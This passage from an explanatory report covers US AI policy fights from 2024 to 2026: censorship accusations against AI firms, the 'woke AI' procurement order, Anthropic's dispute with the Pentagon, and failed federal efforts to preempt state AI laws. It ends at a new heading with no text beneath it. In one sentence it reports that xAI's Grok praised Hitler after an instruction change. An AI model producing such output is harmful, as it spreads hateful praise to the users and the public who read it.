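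By December 2024, Marc Andreessen was accusing the AI companies themselves of censorship. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* introduces him as a Trump donor who had backed Democrats for most of the previous three decades. In the interview, which UnHerd (2024) quotes at length, he said that AI companies had learned from social media and decided to build their "censorship machine" at the outset. He said large groups of employees wrote the policies and encoded them in the models. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative campaign against online censorship, also reports his claim that the companies had hired many social media moderators for the job. David Sacks, whom Trump had just chosen as his AI adviser, shared a clip with the comment "Make Orwell Fiction Again".

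This was harsher than Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023, in which he wrote that his enemies were bad ideas and "not bad people", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. He now said the bias was "100% intentional". The manifesto's list of bad ideas included existential risk, tech ethics and "trust and safety", the industry's name for content moderation, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

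Some evidence supports the account of social media. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. But two months earlier, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court had thrown out a lawsuit over such pressure because the plaintiffs could not tie the officials' requests to their alleged harm. The Court did not decide whether the pressure had amounted to coercion.

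Andreessen was less reliable on alignment. He wrote that people who feared extinction used the term "AI safety", while people worried about harm to society used "AI alignment". But safety researchers had been calling their own work "alignment" for years. He did notice that they disliked the confusion, and that some wanted to rename their field "AI notkilleveryoneism". Still, he had a reason to conflate the two kinds of work, because AI companies were using techniques from alignment research to make their chatbots polite and inoffensive.

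### What training does to a model

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text based on patterns in its training data. In further training, people, or another model that follows written rules, compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Developers can use this method to teach a model to be brief, refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas, avoid ethnic slurs or flatter a political party.

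Andreessen was right that somebody's judgement goes into every chatbot, but that doesn't make all such training political. When a model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, the refusal withholds help with a crime and has nothing to do with taking sides in an election. A researcher who trains a model to let people switch it off isn't trying to influence anyone's opinions.

Much of the work on bias doesn't involve speech either. The health-care algorithm that discriminated against Black patients produced no opinions to censor, and correcting it would change who gets treatment. The censorship argument applies better to work on how chatbots and image generators portray groups of people.

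Andreessen's favourite example came from bias work. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of a Black George Washington. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Andreessen was therefore right that the preference for variety was deliberate, but the historical inaccuracy was a mistake, and close to what safety researchers mean by an alignment failure.

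Removing such preferences does not guarantee neutrality. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok soon praised Hitler on Musk's social network, and xAI apologised and removed the instruction.

### Jordan's letters to sixteen companies

The last part of the argument was that Biden had made censorship of AI official policy. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, set out to prove it on 13 March 2025 with letters to sixteen companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Adobe, but not xAI. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reports that he wanted five years of documents, including communications with the Biden administration about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". The committee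 lists the letters as requests for information, not subpoenas as in Engadget's headline, and separately lists a subpoena that Jordan had sent Alphabet a week earlier.

Jordan's phrases came from Biden's AI programme. Executive Order 14110 used "algorithmic discrimination" in its instructions on civil rights enforcement, and in July 2023 leading developers had promised the White House that they would study how to avoid "harmful bias and discrimination". The order also defined red-teaming as a search for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so its duty to report red-teaming results covered those flaws. That duty is probably the best evidence for Jordan's theory, because a company that expects officials to read its results on discriminatory outputs has a reason to make its model more cautious.

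But the order never told a company what a model should say, and most of its provisions on discrimination had nothing to do with chatbots. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished lawful persuasion from unlawful threats meant to suppress speech. By that standard, getting companies to promise research was lawful unless officials threatened them, and Jordan was asking the companies for evidence of threats. His own letters also put pressure on the companies, because he had the power to issue subpoenas and treated ordinary work on bias as grounds for suspicion.

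### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI", although the safety camp normally uses "existential threat" for other dangers. It cites the Gemini pictures and a chatbot that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

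The order directs agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", and does not regulate AI that companies sell to the public. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

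Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. If an agency finds that a model breaks them and the vendor doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order also made the neutrality rule easier to comply with by letting companies disclose the instructions, specifications or evaluations that shape the model's answers.

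OMB's guidance came out in December, three weeks late, and was milder than the order's title suggests. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies must ask each vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product;
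- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

If an agency wants more, it can ask about a model's standing instructions, what its safety filters block, its red-teaming, and its scores on tests of political bias. It can also ask what the developer changed to satisfy any government other than the federal one, which would include the European Union and states with AI laws, such as Colorado. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them anyway. It expires after two years.

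Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, partly so that buyers could see whether a system worked worse for some groups. The order against "woke AI" therefore made one of the ethics camp's tools part of federal purchasing. The order had also become a fairly ordinary disclosure rule. According to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the guidance bars no particular model.

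Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. In May the Energy Department issued its own instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, went further in a draft clause for AI suppliers, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March version asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a system complied. By June the GSA had loosened much of the clause, but Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that it had made this duty stricter, so that contractors must simply ensure compliance. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says they must also ensure that a model is "developed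 and monitored" according to the principles. This would be hard for a reseller that had no part in training the model. The GSA took comments on the draft until 3 August.

### Can rules about bias compel speech?

Laws about a chatbot's answers can amount to censorship in some cases. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment protects. A chatbot developer could argue that its choices about answers deserve the same protection. If a state made the developer liable whenever its chatbot described a group in a way that reinforced a stereotype, the developer would have to make the model express the state's view of that group, or prevent it from discussing the group, to avoid lawsuits.

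A rule against bias could also conflict with truth-seeking, in the order's sense, for a mathematical reason. Statisticians showed in 2016 and 2017 that when two groups differ in how often something happens, such as defaulting on a loan, an imperfect risk score generally can't meet two common standards of fairness at once: that a given score means the same risk in both groups, and that the error rates are equal. A regulator who insists on equal error rates has chosen one contested standard over another, and may force the developer to make the score less accurate.

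The argument is much weaker when software makes decisions about people. A landlord who turns away a tenant can't claim free speech protection just because a program recommended it. Discrimination law has covered such decisions for decades, and Colorado's 2024 law applied to similar decisions about matters like jobs, loans and housing, not to what chatbots say about race.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the same accusation of compelled speech against Trump's order. In letters to the heads of the big AI companies in July 2025, he called the order unconstitutional and urged them to fight it. He argued that companies that wanted federal contracts would now have a financial reason to stop their chatbots from producing anything that might upset the administration. Jordan had accused Biden of roughly the same thing. The *Moody* decision also helps Markey's case, since the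 court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

The administration argues that a customer may choose what to buy, and the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. But companies tend to sell agencies versions of the models they sell to everyone else, so a condition on federal sales can change what the public gets. The order also names specific ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, while Biden's order had no comparable list. Vought's guidance is easier to defend than the order, because a company can satisfy most of it with paperwork. The GSA's stricter wording would strengthen Markey's objection again, because someone in government would have to decide whether an answer was neutral.

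### The charge that fear pays

Accelerationists often mixed the censorship charge with one of regulatory capture, claiming that "doomers" spread fear so that regulation would protect established companies from competitors. The censorship charge requires evidence that political pressure changes models' outputs, whereas the regulatory capture charge requires evidence that a company wants a rule because its rivals can't afford to follow it. The two charges are also in some tension, because the government pressures companies in one and companies manipulate the government in the other.

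In a 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed a comparison that economists draw from Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who hope regulation will give them a cartel. He also counted many professional critics as bootleggers, writing that AI safety experts and AI ethicists alike "are paid to be doomers". He included the ethicists even though ethics advocates had been making a similar complaint about executives who signed the statement on extinction.

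Sacks brought the charge into government. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. Sacks replied on social media that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Days later he added that the company wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states like California.

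Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the California safety law his company had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its competitors. The suspicion of self-interest had some basis, because a rich company can more easily pay for audits and lawyers. But OpenAI, Meta and Google were also rich and had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which is evidence against the idea that such laws favour large developers. Andreessen's firm also had an interest in the outcome, because it invests in startups that would prefer to avoid the rules. The California law dealt with catastrophic risk and had no provisions on bias. Sacks had joined the two accusations by applying the label "Woke AI" to a company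 he suspected of supporting regulation out of self-interest.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Trump used the same label in 2026 for something that had even less to do with bias. This account comes mainly from a federal ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had been selling the military a special version of its model, Claude, under a policy that forbade, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

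Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't foreseen. So the company was defending a limit on machines acting without human control, which the safety camp would recognise, and a limit on surveillance, which has concerned the ethics camp for years.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejected both models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military work. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and then gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without such limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military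 systems, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump attacked Anthropic in the terms accelerationists use for the ethics camp, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs", and ordered every agency to stop using its products. Within hours, defence secretary Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In his post he blamed effective altruism, a term accelerationists use when they attack the safety camp.

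The disputed limits on military use of Claude were promises in a contract, and none concerned race, sex or what Claude said on political subjects. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. By this point "woke" covered any moral condition a supplier placed on its product.

On 27 August the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the judge in its headline. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. They had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and instead cited a lack of "trust" in a company that criticised them in the press. The judge noted that the department had kept negotiating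 with Anthropic after declaring it a danger. She held that the military could choose any supplier it liked but couldn't punish one for its opinions.

The government had also relied on a separate legal designation, which Anthropic challenged in Washington, losing by two votes to one on 25 September. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive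 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals court's ruling upholds restrictions from the same dispute in which a lower court called the government's conduct unconstitutional retaliation.

### Who defended whom

Anthropic had a wide range of defenders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, supported it in court. So did the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group whose lawyers announced its brief in BCLP (2026). *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, treated the case as a First Amendment question about whether the government had punished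 a company for its views on safety and civil liberties. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed their own brief in a personal capacity. They shared Anthropic's worry about what current AI systems might do in surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Civil rights groups objected to the same contract term elsewhere. The GSA's draft clause would have required AI suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful government purpose", which is close to what Hegseth had demanded. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the draft's timing with the Anthropic dispute. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked the agency to narrow this language so that it would not undermine civil and human rights, and to give affected communities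 a part in reporting how the systems performed. This is better evidence of shared interests than a joint statement would be, because the civil rights groups had their own reasons for objecting. But they were defending a limit on government power that both camps wanted, which is very different from a safety group defending research on biased chatbots, the work Trump's order had singled out.

When officials attacked bias work itself, organisations usually moved away from it. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Anthropic answered the charge of wokeness by measuring Claude's neutrality. In November 2025 it published a test that gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and compared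 the answers, a method that Vought suggested to agencies in guidance a month later. Such a test is useful, and a company that wants customers of all opinions has good reason to run it. But in using it to answer the charge, Anthropic also accepted the administration's definition of bias as favouring a party, which leaves out whether a system treats Black and white applicants alike.

Safety researchers could honestly describe part of their work, such as stopping models from helping hackers, as "security". People who audit hiring software had no equivalent word to offer a government interested in China and cyberattacks. But security language did not always protect those who used it. Trump called Anthropic woke even though the company had already passed an eighteen-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and intelligence and defence agencies had been using its models since 2024.

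## How did the 2025 attempts to block state AI laws fail?

After the federal repeals of early 2025, the states were both camps' best hope for new binding rules on AI companies. Republicans in Washington tried to override state AI rules three times that year, through a budget bill, the annual defence bill and an executive order. The Senate struck the first attempt from the budget bill, and House leaders dropped the second before a vote. Trump signed the executive order, but a president cannot cancel a state law, and by late November 2026 the order had not led to a court ruling against one.

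### Ten years without state AI laws

On 11 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. Section 43201, which the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces, gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems. In the first version quoted by Tech Policy Press, the section also barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The term "automated decision systems" covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation to influence a human decision, so it included much software that few people would call AI.

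The committee revised the clause before the House voted. The revised version applied to laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempted laws with criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports. The interstate commerce condition barely narrowed the clause, since almost all commercial software crosses state lines. The criminal exemption was more useful because it would still have let states jail people for making deepfake pornography, but most state AI laws rely on civil penalties.

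States could also have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. For example, a rejected tenant could still have sued a landlord under ordinary housing law, but the state could not have enforced a law requiring the landlord's software supplier to test for bias.

According to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the moratorium would have overridden existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, along with more than 1,000 pending bills. The ethics camp would have lost laws it had already won, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The safety camp had no comparable state law yet, but the moratorium would have prevented California and New York from enforcing the safety laws they passed later in 2025.

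The House passed the whole package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose no vote would have defeated the bill, said in June that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

### Why the Senate brought in broadband

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority when most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, so a plain ban on state laws looked vulnerable. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio senator who favoured overriding the states, was unsure that it could get through, according to The Financial Express' *House Republicans include a 10 year ban on US states regulating AI*.

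Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His committee's 5 June text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending internet service, mostly in rural areas. States that wanted a share of the new money would have to leave AI unregulated for ten years. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, concluded that this satisfied the Byrd Rule (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

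The change solved the procedural problem but created a political one. In theory, a state could now keep its AI laws by refusing the money. But opponents thought the drafting might also endanger a state's share of the original $42 billion, though Cruz's office denied this. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Republican senators complained that their states had valuable AI laws and that the clause put popular internet grants at risk.

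### A deal that lasted less than a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reason to protect her state's Elvis Act of 2024, which forbids using AI to mimic a musician's voice without consent. The music industry is important to Nashville. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* describes her as the leader of the effort to remove the clause.

Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics objected that a company could use this phrase to challenge almost any law that cost it money, including the child-safety laws the compromise was meant to protect.

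Blackburn withdrew within 24 hours. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She wanted Congress to pass laws on privacy and children's safety before blocking the states from doing so. On the Senate floor, she listed several such bills that Congress had failed to pass and said it was the states that had acted (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

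She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, to offer an amendment striking the clause. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, during an all-night session. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the rest of the package three days later.

### Why the margin was misleading

Cruz, who had written the Senate version, urged colleagues to strike the clause and was among the 99 senators who voted to do so. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) reports that Cruz and Blackburn both voted to remove it after their deal collapsed. Cruz had by then withdrawn the compromise, so Republicans who voted for the original would have gone on record against child-safety groups, and perhaps their own governors, with little chance of winning.

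The result might have been very different a day earlier. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to Sentinel Colorado. Cruz had just lost and may have exaggerated how close he came, but the seat count makes his claim plausible. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to strike the clause. Blackburn and Josh Hawley were already known opponents of the original version, and the deal would have removed Blackburn from that group. The outcome probably depended on a few Republican votes. The 99–1 tally does not reflect how close the contest was, because senators did not want to be on the losing side.

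The moratorium's supporters still wanted it, and within months they were looking for another bill to attach it to. They included David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology advisers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

### The defence bill

In November 2025, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach measures that could not pass alone. On 19 November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump had publicly endorsed the idea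 the day before, calling for a single federal standard and warning that China would otherwise catch up.

The defence bill didn't have to satisfy the Byrd Rule, so it could ban state AI laws directly, without any link to broadband. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore support from Democrats, most of whom opposed a ban. The leaders of the armed services committees didn't want to endanger a military bill over it. Among Republicans, Hawley and Greene still opposed preemption, as did Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. In late November, 36 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to leave state laws alone.

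Supporters also had not agreed on a text. Some talked about combining preemption with federal protections for children or with a national standard for AI developers, but they had not published a proposal that Congress could vote on. On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill wasn't the best place for the measure and that leaders would look for another. Because there was no vote this time, it is hard to know how much support the measure had.

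### The December order

Trump already had an alternative, a draft executive order against state AI laws that had leaked in November. On 11 December he signed a revised version as Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he argued that "excessive State regulation" was obstructing American companies, and directed the federal government to act against state laws until Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard".

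| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Deny listed states the broadband money left over after network construction, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
| All agencies | Consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting laws, unless they agree not to enforce them | None |
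| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | 90 days |
| Presidential advisers | Draft a bill that overrides conflicting state laws | None |

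The draft bill had to exempt state laws that protect children, regulate data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or govern states' own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could add other subjects later. These exemptions apply only to the bill and do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

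### What an order can do to state law

State AI laws in force on 10 December were still in force on 12 December, after the executive order, because an executive order binds only federal officials. To override a state law, the administration needs a statute from Congress, a valid regulation under powers Congress has granted, or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked state laws.

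The president also has limited control over grants. Congress decides how federal money may be spent, and Supreme Court precedent requires it to state clearly any conditions it places on states. An agency can add a condition about AI only if the statute behind the grant allows it. The order therefore repeatedly qualifies its threats with phrases such as "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

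Still, a governor who expects a lawsuit and the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars may ask legislators to weaken a bill before any court rules. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California was the state hit hardest, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016, and that its officials were worried.

### What the order had produced by late 2026

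The attorney general announced the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to all Justice Department employees (Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). In April the department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI discrimination law. This was apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law*. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's statement on the case did not mention the task force. It also notes that the department's complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states, although such effects were among Trump's main justifications for the order.

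The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for listing onerous state AI laws, and still had not published the list when Jenner & Block wrote that spring. The broadband penalty applies to states on the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication. The FCC regulates broadcasting and communications networks, and its authority over AI models is also doubtful.

Meanwhile, about $20 billion in broadband money was on hold. Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, told a House subcommittee in June that guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)). In September her agency assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. It also said that further guidance on non-deployment funds, the money covered by Trump's threat, would not come right away (Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming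 Soon, NTIA Says* (2026)). The delay itself may have put pressure on states, but it affected those with few AI laws as well as those with many.

On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state law may be deceiving their customers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). If a state required a company to do something that federal law treated as deception, the federal law would prevail. The statement turned the accelerationists' complaint about censorship into a legal theory. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the law that the statement used as its main example.

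The FTC's theory also has a weakness, since an employer covered by a law like Colorado's can correct an unfair ranking of applicants without deceiving anybody. A policy statement does not bind the courts either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

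Trump's advisers published their recommendations for a bill in March 2026, but Congress had not passed one by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not stop states from legislating. Six months after it, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, reached a similar conclusion in December, according to Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026).

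### The case for preemption

The case for a national rule is better than its failures in Congress might suggest. A company that sells hiring software nationwide may face different definitions of an automated decision, and different notice or audit requirements, in Colorado, Illinois and New York City. Google can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a startup with ten employees may avoid some states. Moreno argued that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce.

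Supporters of blocking state laws also argue that one state's rules can bind people who had no vote on them. A developer doesn't usually train a separate model for each state, so it may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. Californian legislators would then be making policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. Supporters also say that China gains if state rules delay American developers, and that state legislatures don't have to consider the consequences for national security.

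Opponents had a strong argument against the moratorium in particular, because it would have removed conflicting rules without replacing them with a common one. Many of them wanted federal regulation. Blackburn said she would accept limits on the states once Congress had passed its own protections. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, with federal oversight of safety testing, while keeping the states' power to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026)). Such a law would set a minimum that states could exceed, which would protect people in states with weak laws but leave companies with some of the variation they complain about.

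The number of state bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which was sympathetic to the moratorium, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals. Most state bills never pass, and many AI laws cover a single subject, such as deepfakes in elections. States can also spare small companies, as California did in its frontier-safety law.

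The interstate commerce argument is a sound reason for Congress to act, since Congress clearly has the power, but it helps the administration less in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on housing pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of the costs fell on farmers elsewhere. A state AI law that applies to products sold within the state could probably survive a similar challenge.

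The argument about competition with China depends on which state laws are at issue. Rules on hiring software or insurance decisions have little effect on how fast a lab can train its next model. Rules for frontier developers might slow training, although existing state laws mainly require safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. When Trump cancelled the signing of his cybersecurity order in May 2026, he said the United States was ahead of China, and by then states had been adding AI laws for years.

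The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models, which companies build once and sell everywhere, and weakest for decisions about jobs, housing and insurance, which states have regulated for generations. Trump's priorities were the opposite. The only state law he singled out in the December order was Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and that law dealt with discrimination. His choice makes more sense as part of the campaign against "woke AI" than as an attempt to help American AI labs compete.

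### Who stopped the moratorium?

Almost everyone who opposed the moratorium could claim some credit for its defeat. Hendrix lists consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, religious organisations, state legislators and attorneys general. Cruz blamed "outside interests", including China, Gavin Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union. But Democrats were going to vote against the moratorium anyway, so the outcome in July depended on those who could influence a few Republican senators.

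Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. It was hard to accuse a senator who agreed with Sanders of siding with the left. She called the vote a "monumental win for Republican Governors" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Forty attorneys general, including many Republicans, had also objected to the moratorium, which would have suspended their own enforcement powers.

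Child-safety groups probably did more to break up the final deal. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, joined other bereaved parents in asking Congress to remove the clause. Blackburn, who had spent years on children's online safety, cited the needs of people like these parents as her reason for withdrawing from the deal. She may also have been motivated by the music industry's interests and by her own plans to run for governor of Tennessee, which she announced five weeks later.

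The two camps mattered less at that point, and the best evidence is Cruz's offer. His exemptions covered children and artists because he thought he had to satisfy those interests to win the remaining votes. He offered no exemption for laws against algorithmic discrimination or on catastrophic risk, and Blackburn accepted those terms, though only for a day. The White House likewise put child safety first among the subjects its bill had to leave to the states, and named neither camp's main concern. Both camps lobbied against the moratorium and helped make it controversial, but if Blackburn had kept to the deal, it would probably have blocked state laws on both subjects for five years.

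They may have had more influence over the defence bill, which needed Democratic votes. Their influence will grow in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Democrats won those majorities in November 2026, after a campaign in which candidates from both parties raised concerns about AI, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any new attempt to override state laws will need Democratic support, and the sponsors of the leading House bill have already begun rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

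## Did frontier-safety laws fare better in the states than discrimination laws?

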